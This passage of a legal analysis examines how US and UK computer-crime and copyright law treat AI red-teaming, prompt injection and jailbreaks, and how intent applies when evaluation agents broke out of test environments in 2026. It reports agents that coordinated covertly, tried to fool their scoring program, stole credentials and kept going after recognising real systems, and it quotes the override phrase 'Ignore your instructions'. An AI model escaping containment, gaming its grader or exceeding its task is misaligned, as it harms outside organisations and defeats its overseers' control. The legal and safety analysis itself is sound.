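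Prompt injection in the narrower sense, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, makes it unclear who gained access. Albert and colleagues imagine an innocent person whose AI tool reads the page and follows the hidden text. That person accessed the computer without intending to, while the attacker, who acted intentionally, may never have accessed it. Cornell Policy Review calls this a gap because, on a strict reading of *Van Buren*, the attack succeeds without anyone exceeding their authorized access. The Perplexity ruling does not close the gap, because the judges held that an AI assistant cannot itself be the intruder.

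The gap matters for incidents like EchoLeak, which the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend cites. In that 2025 incident, a malicious email reportedly drew data out of services connected to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Some law probably applies to a person who does this to steal from a company. A court could treat the innocent user as the attacker's tool and hold the attacker responsible, much as someone who sends a child into a shop to steal is still guilty of theft. Albert and colleagues discuss a similar theory for attackers who plant instructions in data that a developer will later use for training, but they call it novel and say a court might not accept it.

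Someone can copy a model by breaking into a server and downloading the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. That is ordinary hacking, and a prosecutor can charge it without arguing that prompting a model is hacking. Someone can also copy a model by asking it a great many questions and training an imitation on the answers. The developer allows the service to give those answers, so its complaint is mainly about breach of contract, at least until it revokes permission, as Facebook did with Power Ventures. The hacking argument is weaker still if the developer has published the weights. Someone who retrains such a model to remove its refusals already has the whole model, which is why *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* calls it a stretch to describe even this retraining as hacking.

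A prompt injection that makes a model disclose another person's records is closer to the information offence than any other technique that manipulates a model. The records are real and belong to someone else, and the operator normally has a login system meant to keep customers out of each other's records. This technique also most closely resembles SQL injection.

### When a prompt causes damage

The intentional damage offence in § 1030(a)(5)(A) avoids most of these difficulties because it does not depend on areas or gates. A prompt fits the ordinary meaning of "information" or a "command" sent to a computer, so the dispute is about damage.

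Courts have generally held that the CFAA's definition of damage, which refers to the "integrity or availability" of data and systems, does not cover a loss of confidentiality, such as revealing a secret. A jailbreak changes only the user's own conversation and leaves the model's weights and other customers' service unchanged, though a prosecutor might argue that it impairs the model's integrity by making it behave in ways its developer did not intend.

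A prompt that disrupts the service for other people may legally count as damage. In *Pulte Homes* (2011), a union's supporters flooded a building company with calls and emails, and a federal appeals court held that a transmission causes damage if it "weakens a sound computer system" or reduces the owner's ability to use it. Under that definition, Albert and colleagues think a prompt that shuts a chatbot down for other users would count, even if the outage were temporary, and that one that permanently corrupts the model's answers to other users probably would too. Proving that an attack caused the problem could be difficult, because models sometimes develop strange behaviour without being attacked. The union in *Pulte Homes* avoided liability for the two lesser damage offences because it was free to email the company, and a chatbot user with a valid account could make the same argument.

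A defendant might also invoke the First Amendment, since a prompt is often an English sentence. In 2008 the Boston transit authority tried to use the damage offence against three MIT students who planned a conference talk on how to ride the subway free. The judge suggested at a hearing that "information" in the statute means something technical, like the code and commands listed beside it, but the case settled without a written opinion on the point. Albert and colleagues doubt that a damage claim over a prompt such as "Ignore your instructions" would survive constitutional review. They also give the opposing argument that a prompt works on a machine as code does and so deserves less protection than ordinary speech. That argument seems strong when the tester knows the prompt will crash a server.

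### Locks on copyrighted works

Researchers also worry about section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 statute. The section bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc. AI services run on copyrighted software, so a company could claim that its safeguards are measures of this kind.

The statute's definition makes that claim difficult. A measure controls access if, in its ordinary operation, it requires a person to apply information or a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Encryption that requires a key fits that definition, but a model's refusal does not, because no key or password would turn it into an answer, and a user who gets around it still has no access to the underlying software.

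Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from the ban on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. In the round that ended in 2024, petitioners asked for an exemption for research into the trustworthiness of generative AI. According to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, the exemption would have let independent researchers bypass technical measures to look for bias and harmful outputs. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, supported an exemption modelled on the existing one for security research.

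The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the proposed exemption for AI security research, and the Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024. Perlmutter accepted that trustworthy AI was important but found that the researchers' problems came from "third-party control of online platforms" rather than section 1201. She thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to help. HackerOne adds that the petitioners had not produced enough evidence that the section deterred the research. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, said the refusal was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

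Although the Copyright Office refused the researchers' request, its reasoning helped them on balance. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Office regarded several common methods as outside section 1201's ban, including jailbreak prompts, prompt injection and opening new accounts. A researcher who receives a letter threatening a section 1201 claim can now cite the Office's view. Courts do not have to follow that view, and it offers no protection against a CFAA claim or a suit for breach of contract.

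Alger (2024) cautions in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA* that other techniques may still violate the section. If a phone maker ships an encrypted model inside its software, a researcher who decrypts the file to examine the model directly is bypassing a real lock. The existing exemption for good-faith security research might cover a researcher looking for a security flaw, but it is a poor fit for one testing whether the model discriminates. Exemptions also cover only the act of bypassing a lock, not distributing a tool made for that purpose.

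The next round of exemptions is under way. U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) announced on 28 October 2026 that the Register intended to recommend renewing the security research exemption and every other current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which needs a fuller review. U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists the current exemptions, and none is specific to AI research, so AI researchers would need to win a new or expanded one. The Office has grouped the requests it will consider into ten classes, but its overview of the round does not identify one for AI research. Supporters of new exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to file their evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and any exemptions granted would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

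### Cases 1 and 2

The researcher in case 1 has probably not committed a CFAA offence. The account is valid, the model's answer is new text, and the refusal is unlikely to count as a gate. Section 1201 adds little to the risk. The risk would be higher if the researcher used the jailbreak to extract the system prompt, and much higher if they used someone else's login or deliberately brought the service down for other customers. In the ordinary version of the case, the remaining legal exposure is for breach of the terms of service.

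In case 2, it is unclear whether tricking the shop's assistant counts as getting past a gate. The researcher's best defence is that they never entered the area holding the stranger's order. The shop had given its assistant access to the database, and the researcher got the assistant to reveal what it found there. That defence is credible under *Van Buren*, but a judge who sees a stranger's address on the researcher's screen may well prefer the comparison with SQL injection.

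The argument about innocent users gives little help to the researcher, who both planted the instruction and received the result. It would fit better if a shop employee had asked the assistant to summarize the day's messages and the assistant had then emailed the data out. It is also safer for the researcher if the hidden instruction only reads data, because one that deliberately deletes or alters the stranger's order could bring in the damage offence.

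## How the UK Computer Misuse Act applies

Under the CMA, access is unauthorized when nobody entitled to control it has consented, so a British court would ask what the owner had agreed to and whether the defendant knew the limits of that agreement. It would not need to decide whether a chatbot's refusal is a gate. The consent test makes the Act broader than the CFAA in all three test cases below, although the Act's damage offences require more fault.

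### The five offences

Parliament has amended the Act several times since 1990, and the Act now contains five main offences. The table gives the maximum prison term for each after a trial on indictment, the procedure for serious cases. Magistrates can also try every offence except the one in section 3ZA, with lower maximum sentences.

| Offence | Act | Mental element | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
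| Section 1 | Making a computer perform any function in order to get unauthorized access to a program or data | Intent to get access, and knowledge that it is unauthorized | 2 years |
| Section 2 | Committing the section 1 offence as a step towards a more serious crime, such as theft or blackmail | As for section 1, plus intent to commit the further crime or help someone else commit it | 5 years |
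| Section 3 | Any unauthorized act in relation to a computer | Knowledge that the act is unauthorized, plus intent to impair a computer, program or data or to hinder access, or recklessness about doing so | 10 years |
| Section 3ZA | An unauthorized act that causes, or creates a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security | Knowledge that the act is unauthorized, plus intent or recklessness about the serious damage | 14 years, or life if the act caused or significantly risked death, illness, injury or serious damage to national security |
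| Section 3A | Making, adapting, supplying, offering or obtaining a tool for offences under sections 1, 3 or 3ZA | Intent that someone use it for such an offence or, for a supplier, belief that this is likely; a person who obtains it in order to pass it on must mean it for such use | 2 years |

A person can commit the section 1 offence without gaining access to the target computer. The offence is complete once they make any computer do something with the required intent and knowledge. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, its guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, notes that this computer can be their own. A researcher who types a command meant to open a stranger's files is therefore guilty even if the stranger's server rejects it. The CFAA's information offence requires the person to obtain information, although American prosecutors can charge an attempt.

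The intent does not have to be directed at any particular computer or data, so a person who scans thousands of machines to see what they can find can still be guilty. "Access" includes copying data, altering it, running a program and having information displayed on a screen.

Section 2 rarely applies to good-faith testers because they do not plan a further crime. Section 3 can apply to them, since even temporary impairment counts and recklessness is enough. But neither section 3 nor section 3ZA has an equivalent of the CFAA's § 1030(a)(5)(C), which can make an intruder guilty of causing damage despite taking every care to avoid it.

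### What the owner has agreed to

Section 17 defines "unauthorised" separately for access and for other acts. For access, consent must cover access "of the kind in question", so permission for one kind does not extend to another. For other acts, such as flooding a server, consent must come from someone who is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide whether to allow the act.

The House of Lords explained how specific this consent must be in a 1999 extradition case, reported in SCL's *RE Allison; v Bow Street Magistrates’ Court, Ex Parte Allison* (1999). A credit analyst at American Express in Florida had authority to view the records of customers who owed the company money. Her login also opened accounts she had not been assigned. She looked at some of these and passed the details to accomplices, who forged credit cards. The judges held that her access was unauthorized because,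 under section 1, she needed authority to access the actual data, not just data "of the same kind".

No technical barrier kept the analyst out of those accounts. An American defendant in her position could argue after *Van Buren* that she did not exceed her authorized access because nothing blocked it, but that argument fails under the CMA if the employer's instructions were clear. The Crown Prosecution Service takes *Allison* to mean that an employee is guilty only if the employer clearly defined the limits of their authority.

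An earlier British case, *DPP v Bignell*, resembles *Van Buren* more closely. Two police officers asked an operator to search the police national computer for private purposes. The court found no section 1 offence because, as The Independent reported, the officers had authority to access the data even though their purpose was unauthorized. In *Allison*, the House of Lords criticized that reasoning but accepted the result because the officers might only have asked the operator to use the computer. The operator had authority to answer requests made in proper form. A British officer who ran the search personally, as Van Buren did, could not safely rely on *Bignell*.

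Computer owners often consent without saying so. The main case on implied consent is the High Court's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006). After an insurance company dismissed David Lennon, then 16, he used a program to send its servers an estimated five million emails, most of them in the name of its human resources manager. His lawyer argued that an email server exists to receive email, so the company had consented to each message. The trial judge ruled that there was no case to answer, and prosecutors appealed.

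Mr Justice Jack agreed that someone who runs an email server normally consents to receiving email, much as a householder consents to visitors walking up the path to the front door. But the householder does not consent to "having his letter box choked with rubbish". The judge suggested that if Lennon had asked first, the company would have welcomed a message about his dismissal but refused the flood of emails.

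The judgment concerned an older version of section 3, but that version defined consent in nearly the same words. The judgment makes the sender's purpose relevant, which *Van Buren* largely rules out under the CFAA. The union supporters in *Pulte Homes* escaped the CFAA's two lesser damage offences because they were free to email the company, but Lennon lost with much the same argument. Lord Justice Keene, the other judge, took a narrower view. He thought an owner might be taken to consent to unwanted emails that do no harm, but not to a quantity likely to overwhelm the server.

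### Why good motives do not help

Motive is not part of the intent or knowledge that section 1 requires. *Computer (Mis)use and the Law* (Wilson, 2019) explains that supporters of the offence justified it by treating hacking as digital trespass that compromises a system's integrity. On that view, hacking is wrong even if the hacker means well.

On New Year's Eve 2004, after the Indian Ocean tsunami, Daniel Cuthbert, a professional security tester, gave £30 through a charity appeal's website. The site was slow and looked crude, and he began to worry that he had given his card details to fraudsters. He edited the web address to see whether he could open folders above the public ones. The server denied him access, and he thought no more about it. Peter Sommer, an expert witness for Cuthbert's defence, describes the case in SCL's *Computer Misuse Prosecutions*.

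The attempt had set off an alarm at British Telecom, which ran the donation system, and investigators easily traced Cuthbert because he had just entered his name and address. In his police interview he panicked and at first blamed another computer, which Sommer thinks contributed to the decision to prosecute. The logs showed no other attack and no attempt at concealment, and the defence pointed out that Cuthbert had the skills to do serious damage undetected.

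District Judge Quentin Purdy convicted Cuthbert under section 1 in October 2005 "with some considerable regret" (Oates, 2005, *Tsunami hacker convicted*). He said that "unauthorised access, however praiseworthy the motives, is an offence" (iTnews, *The Cuthbert conviction*). Cuthbert had to pay a £400 fine and £600 in costs, and The Register's *Security pros savage Tsunami hacker verdict* (2005) said he might never work in the industry again.

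A ruling at this level does not bind other courts, but it is hard to fault on the wording of the Act. Cuthbert's lawyers could show that he meant no harm, but under the Act they needed to raise doubt about whether he knew he lacked permission. That defence can succeed if, for example, a client gives a penetration tester the wrong list of addresses and the tester unknowingly attacks a stranger's server. Even recklessness about whether the access is authorized is not enough for a conviction.

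A tester who believes that the owner would have consented if asked is in a weaker position. *New Clause 52* (2024), a proposed amendment recorded by TheyWorkForYou, would have protected people who reasonably believed that the owner would have consented had they known the circumstances and the reasons, but its sponsor withdrew it. Such a tester could argue from *Lennon*, where the judge considered what the company would have said if asked. However, the judge used that question to limit consent that the owner had already implied by running an email server, and few owners do anything that implies consent to an attempt to get around their security.

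Motive can still affect the sentence, and prosecutors can decide that a charge is not in the public interest. In February 2026, the government was developing a limited defence to section 1, a minister told MPs in a debate published by TheyWorkForYou.

### Borders and police powers

The Act applies if the conduct has a "significant link" with the part of the United Kingdom where the case is brought. For section 1, that link exists if either the person or the target computer was there at the time. A researcher in Leeds who probes a server in Texas can therefore break both British and American law, as can a researcher in Texas who probes a hospital computer in Leeds. The US Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith research does not bind British prosecutors.

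Since 2015 the Act has also applied to British nationals acting abroad, if their conduct is also a crime in the country where they act. For an offence under section 3ZA, serious damage in the United Kingdom is a sufficient link even if the person and the computer are both elsewhere. The Crown Prosecution Service suggests that activity passing through a server in England or Wales could also create a link, but a defendant could contest this because the Act does not list transit alone as a link.

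Section 10 preserves powers of search, inspection and seizure under other legislation, and any other enactment that authorizes or requires the conduct. It also prevents a website owner from keeping investigators out with a notice that bars police officers. Companies and universities cannot use section 10 to justify their own tests. A public body that tests AI systems can use the section only if an enactment gives that body the power to carry out those tests.

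### Publishing prompts, test tools and models

A person can be guilty under section 3A before anyone has attacked a computer. The section calls a tool an "article", which under section 3A(4) includes any program or data in electronic form, although the Crown Prosecution Service says that the Act does not define the word. A prompt in a text file, a test harness (software that runs attacks automatically and records the results) and a model's weights all fit the description in section 3A(4).

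The CFAA has no general offence of supplying hacking tools. Its closest provision covers trafficking in passwords and similar access information. An American who knowingly helps with a particular crime can still be guilty of aiding it.

Most security tools are useful to both attackers and defenders. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider what the tool does and what thought the supplier gave to who would use it. Sharing a tool with a closed, vetted list of security professionals looks better than posting it openly. Prosecutors should also ask whether the tool was developed solely to commit computer misuse, whether it is widely sold through legitimate commercial channels, whether it has many installations and whether legitimate use is common. They should then compare how an offender used it with its original purpose. The supplier must have believed, not merely suspected,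 that criminal use was likely.

These factors suit established commercial products better than research. A new test harness has no installations or sales when its developer publishes it, even if its purpose is harmless. The guidance also sets no threshold for "likely". If 100,000 people download a tool, its developer can be almost certain that someone will misuse it, so on a literal reading the developer of any popular security tool would be guilty. Prosecutors can avoid that result by looking at the tool's main purpose and normal use, but courts do not have to follow their guidance.

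The legal risk of publishing a prompt depends mainly on which crime it helps someone commit. Section 3A covers only tools for computer misuse, so it does not apply to a jailbreak that can only be used to extract bomb instructions, unless the jailbreak is itself an offence under section 1 or 3. A prompt injection that makes a named shop's assistant reveal customers' records is much riskier to publish, because another person can copy it and commit the section 1 offence immediately. Waiting until the shop has fixed the flaw removes most of that risk, since the prompt is then unlikely to work. A paper that explains the technique and demonstrates it on a dummy shop is safer still.

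A general test harness is like the scanning tools security professionals already use. The developer's legal position is strong if the harness runs against a model the user controls and the instructions tell users to get permission. It is weaker if the harness comes with a list of live targets and stolen login details.

A model tuned for hacking is the hardest case. Its developer may have trained it to help defenders, but the same ability lets it break into systems, and nobody can recall the weights once they are public. If the developer's own safety assessment predicts that criminals will probably use the model to break into computers, and the developer releases the weights anyway, the assessment could become evidence of the belief that section 3A requires. That gives developers an unfortunate reason to keep such assessments vague. Restricting the model to vetted security teams would help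 on almost every factor in the guidance. A developer that keeps the weights and sells access through its own servers can argue that it supplies a service and not an article, though any attack code the model sends to a customer is still data.

### Cases 1, 2 and 4

The outcome of Case 1, the simple jailbreak, is less certain under British law than under American law. The researcher has consent to use the chatbot, but the developer can argue that its terms limit that consent and that the researcher knew this. *Allison* shows that written terms can limit consent without a technical barrier, and *Lennon* shows that a hostile purpose can take an ordinary message outside the owner's consent.

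The researcher can reply that the analyst in *Allison* opened other people's records and that Lennon overwhelmed a server. A jailbreak on an ordinary account does neither, and Lord Justice Keene's distinction between unwanted and overwhelming emails supports the defence. The researcher probably has the stronger argument, but cannot cite a UK ruling like *Sandvig*, which held that breaking a consumer website's terms does not make access unauthorized.

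A prosecutor might also bring a charge under section 3, arguing that the jailbreak temporarily impaired the operation of the safety filter. That argument seems weak, because the filter keeps running as programmed and only fails to detect one message. By the same reasoning, any email worded to get past a spam filter would impair that filter's operation.

In case 2, the researcher is much more exposed than in the United States. *Allison* requires authority over the actual data, and a customer has none over a stranger's order. Under the CFAA, the outcome could depend on whether the database checked each request or the shop merely told its assistant to keep orders private, but that difference does not matter under the UK Act.

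The researcher might rely on *Bignell* by comparing the assistant to the police operator who ran the search. The comparison is weak because the operator was a person with authority to answer such requests, while the assistant is a program. Section 1 applies to anyone who makes a computer perform a function, and having data displayed on a screen counts as accessing it.

Lack of intent is a better defence. If the researcher only wanted to see whether the assistant would obey a harmless hidden instruction, and the stranger's address appeared unexpectedly, they did not intend to access it. They lose this defence if they repeat the prompt to see whether it reveals another customer's details. Someone who asked for other customers' orders from the start can't use it either, even if the assistant refused.

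The researcher in Case 4 chose the hospitals and told the agent to look for flaws. That makes intent easier to prove than in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) finds no apparent intent to secure unauthorized access.

Reading the hospitals' public pages is normally lawful because publishing a page implies consent to visits. If a hospital tells the researcher to stop, that consent probably ends. The reasoning in *hiQ* protects visits to public pages even after an objection, because no login or similar barrier restricts access. That reasoning does not obviously apply to the UK Act, which makes authorisation depend on consent.

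Trying unlisted addresses is also riskier in Britain. American law on guessed addresses is unsettled, but Cuthbert was convicted in Britain for a single unsuccessful request of a similar kind. An AI agent might make thousands of such requests in an hour. Bypassing a login is an offence in both countries, and under section 3A a researcher may commit an offence by downloading a tool for that purpose, even before running it.

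If the agent crashes a hospital's server, the researcher's state of mind matters more than it does in the United States. A researcher who took care and did not foresee the risk could be guilty under section 1 for bypassing a login, but not under section 3 for the crash. If they knew that their unauthorized requests might overload the server and unreasonably went ahead, the maximum sentence under section 3 is ten years. Section 3ZA could apply if the crash seriously disrupted health services and the researcher was reckless about causing such disruption. The maximum sentence would then be 14 years, or life if the act caused or significantly risked serious harm to patients.

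## Criminal intent when an AI agent breaks into a system

In case 3, a company sets an AI agent to attack targets inside a test environment, and the agent also breaks into an outsider's computer. A person who deliberately broke into that computer would be committing a crime in both the United States and Britain. But both countries' statutes require proof of what the defendant intended or knew, and the company's staff may not have known that the agent had reached the outsider's computer.

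### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. The company was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. An internal research model, trained to be highly persistent, did most of the hacking, and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Agents left the test environment, reached the internet and found publicly exposed login details for Hugging Face users. They then ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

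Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 events in the attackers' log. According to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, OpenAI later put the number of actions at about 17,600, and Hugging Face said the activity lasted five days.

OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program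 that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Some recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway.

Those numbers are estimates, because the investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They did not examine how OpenAI had handled earlier warning signs, so the company's own report is the main public evidence of what its staff knew.

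| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw instances of forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were misusing an internal service to communicate and to move through the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. |
| 5 to 6 July | After the service failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and blocked the routes they knew about. |
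| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed. |
| 17 July | The day after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. |
| 19 to 20 July | A new alert led staff to evidence that OpenAI's own agents were probably responsible. They told Hugging Face and began shutting the tests down. |

OpenAI adds that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not see why it mattered that the agents were communicating with one another. It accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

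OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which ended with a Claude model inside the systems of one of three real organizations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company whose test environment it was using. Anthropic says neither company knew this.

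Claude Opus 4.7 took login credentials from one company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. It continued after recognizing that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, and it used credentials taken from a security company to go further into that company's infrastructure. An unreleased model broke into a third organization's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

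On 19 June an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending, not taking part in a hacking test, broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said in the email that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information.

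The disclosures about US government websites were less serious. OpenAI said on 25 September that its agents had read public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and public Census Bureau data (ABC News, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026). *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports failed hacking attempts against a US Education Department site and Canada's national library and archives, but no case in its data of an agent reaching anything that was not already public. Under *hiQ*, reading open pages is probably lawful whoever does it, so the hard questions about intent concern Hugging Face, Anthropic's three organizations and the Medicare portal.

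### The case for charging the company

To convict a company under the CFAA's information offence, a prosecutor would have to show that the company intentionally accessed the outsider's computer, had no authorization to do so, and obtained information.

The Perplexity ruling helps the prosecutor show that the company accessed the system, because the judges treated the customer, not the AI assistant, as the visitor to Amazon. An internal test has no customer, and the agent runs on servers the company owns or rents. If the visitor has to be whoever is behind the tool, the company is the obvious candidate. The company could answer that Perplexity's customer had asked the assistant to visit Amazon, whereas nobody asked OpenAI's agents to visit Hugging Face, but that argument is about intent, not access.

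Lack of authorization is easy to prove. Hugging Face had not agreed to the test, and agents used software flaws and other people's credentials to get past its controls. They also clearly obtained information.

Prosecutors would have trouble proving intent. The 1984 statute covered people who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorization. Congress changed the word to "intentionally" in 1986, and the Senate committee said it wanted to exclude mistaken, inadvertent and careless access. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Justice Department guidance that prosecutors should be ready to prove that the defendant "was aware of the facts" that made the access unauthorized, at the time of the conduct. OpenAI says nobody there linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, a week after it had ended. Anthropic's staff learned of all three of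 the company's incidents on 24 July.

A prosecutor might instead try to use the agents' reasoning. Some of OpenAI's agents recognized that they were exceeding their task, and Claude Opus 4.7 recognized a real company's systems. The law professor Paul Ohm told senators that the incident reports would read like a confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), federal courts have held companies criminally responsible for what employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. But that rule attributes one person's crime to another, and the Ninth Circuit read "whoever" in the CFAA to exclude AI assistants. It would be strange to hold that software cannot commit the offence and then treat the text it generated as its owner's criminal intent. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability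 for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm also warned the senators that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit hacking charges.

### Where recklessness helps and where it does not

Some lawyers hope to avoid the problem by using § 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers reckless damage. In the law firm Ballard Spahr's alert *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that a company might be reckless if it runs a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards disabled and some connection to the outside world. Such a company knows what the model is for and has chosen to rely on the test environment alone to contain it.

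This plausibly describes OpenAI's conduct in July. Its staff had seen agents reach the internet in May and had found an internal service under hostile control on 5 July, yet they restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI would reply that it had closed the known routes first and that the agents then got out through a separate, unknown flaw. A jury could decide either way, depending on whether it thought the danger lay in particular flaws or in running such persistent agents at all.

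Anthropic's position is better because recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and Anthropic says it believed the machines were offline. It concedes that checking every connection beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. This is evidence of carelessness, which is not enough for this offence.

Even clear proof of recklessness would not be enough, however, because recklessness relates only to the damage and the access must still be intentional. A prosecutor who could prove intentional access that caused damage and loss could already charge the company under subparagraph (C), so recklessness would only raise the maximum sentence. Without proof of intentional access, the charge would fail under both subparagraphs.

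Whether the agents caused damage is also uncertain, because courts have generally not treated copying secrets as damage. The stronger evidence is OpenAI's report that the agents modified a private source code repository and created new workloads with high privileges inside connected clusters. Hugging Face could reasonably argue that this impaired the integrity of its systems, even though the code change never reached its live service.

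Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record why they disabled each safeguard, who approved the decision and what containment they relied on. Such a record can show that a risk was justified, but it also proves that the company knew about it. The record helps most if the precautions it describes were in place when the test ran.

### *Morris* and *Bowen*

Cohen and colleagues cite two older cases that seem at first to fill the gap. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He had tried to limit the copying but misjudged how fast the program would spread, and machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed down or crashed. The federal appeals court in New York upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991). The statute then required prosecutors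 to prove that he intended the unauthorized access, but not that he intended the harm.

Under *Morris*, an AI company could not defend itself by arguing that the program acted without further instructions or that nobody chose the individual victims. But Morris wrote his program to enter computers without permission, using techniques such as guessing passwords, and only the scale of the damage surprised him. Case 3 is much closer to a version in which he released the program on a sealed laboratory network and it escaped because of a faulty cable. The prosecution would then have had to prove its case very differently.

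*Morris* would be a good precedent against someone who releases an agent onto the internet with orders to break into whatever it finds. It would also apply to a company that wrote a test prompt telling agents to use any outside system that helped, knowing the agents were online.

*Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021) is a civil case from Georgia about a remote software update that allegedly damaged customers' cars. The judge allowed the CFAA claim to proceed, finding that the plaintiff had adequately alleged intent even though Porsche had not meant to cause the damage. The case supports treating access through automated software as the company's own access. However, Porsche decided to send the update and knew it was going to customers' cars, so the ruling offers little guidance on software that goes somewhere its owner did not send it. The judge also ruled before any evidence was presented and had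 to assume that the plaintiff's allegations were true.

### Knowledge spread across a company

At OpenAI, one team noticed forbidden internet access in May, on-call responders connected suspicious activity to a hacking test in June, and others found the compromised service in July. A prosecutor could argue that the company knew all of this, even if no single employee did.

The leading American authority is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Federal law required banks to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, and a customer repeatedly took out more than that by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The trial judge told the jury that if several employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of those parts. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge when they divide up work.

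Other courts have been wary of combining several innocent people's knowledge into a guilty mind, and the approach is poorly suited to proving intent. The combined knowledge of OpenAI's staff on 10 July would show that the company knew its agents could escape, reach the internet and take over an internal service, but not that it knew they were entering Hugging Face, because no employee knew this. Combined knowledge could therefore strengthen the case for recklessness without showing that the access was intentional.

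Individual staff face less legal risk. To convict the engineer who started a test, or the responder who let one continue, a prosecutor must prove that person's own intent and cannot attribute colleagues' knowledge to them.

### Whether repetition makes the next break-in knowing

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" for these hacks under the current statute. His view deserves weight, partly because he helped develop the department's policy on good-faith security research and knows how prosecutors read the law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, replied that only the first company this happened to can plead ignorance. After a second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju argues, a company can no longer claim it did not know what its agents could do.

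Kajunju is right that the incidents have changed what every developer knows about the risk. That makes recklessness easier to prove, but knowing that a break-in might happen is different from knowing that one is happening. Criminal law normally treats people as knowing that a result will follow only if they are practically certain of it. In Anthropic's review, six of 141,006 runs ended in a break-in, or about one in 23,500. A company that runs enough tests might expect a few escapes a year without knowingly causing them, just as a haulage firm might expect a few collisions. Anthropic's rate also came from a particular mistake, and correcting that mistake should change the rate.

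Earlier escapes are much stronger evidence of knowledge when the same failure recurs. If agents escaped through an open connection in March and the company ran the same test in April without closing it, staff would know about that specific escape route as well as the general danger. Courts also accept wilful blindness in place of knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court said that this requires a belief that a fact is highly probable and deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company might meet that standard if it stopped keeping network logs after an escape to avoid learning where its agents went. OpenAI's responders in June do not seem to have met it, since they investigated the alert but misjudged it.

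If someone at the company learns that an agent is inside an outsider's system and the company lets the run continue, perhaps to see how far the agent gets, the company is choosing the access from then on and loses the usual defence in case 3. Evaluators therefore need someone with the authority to stop a test at any hour, and a rule that uncertainty about whose machine an agent has reached is enough reason to stop.

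### Executive Order 14409 and the absence of charges

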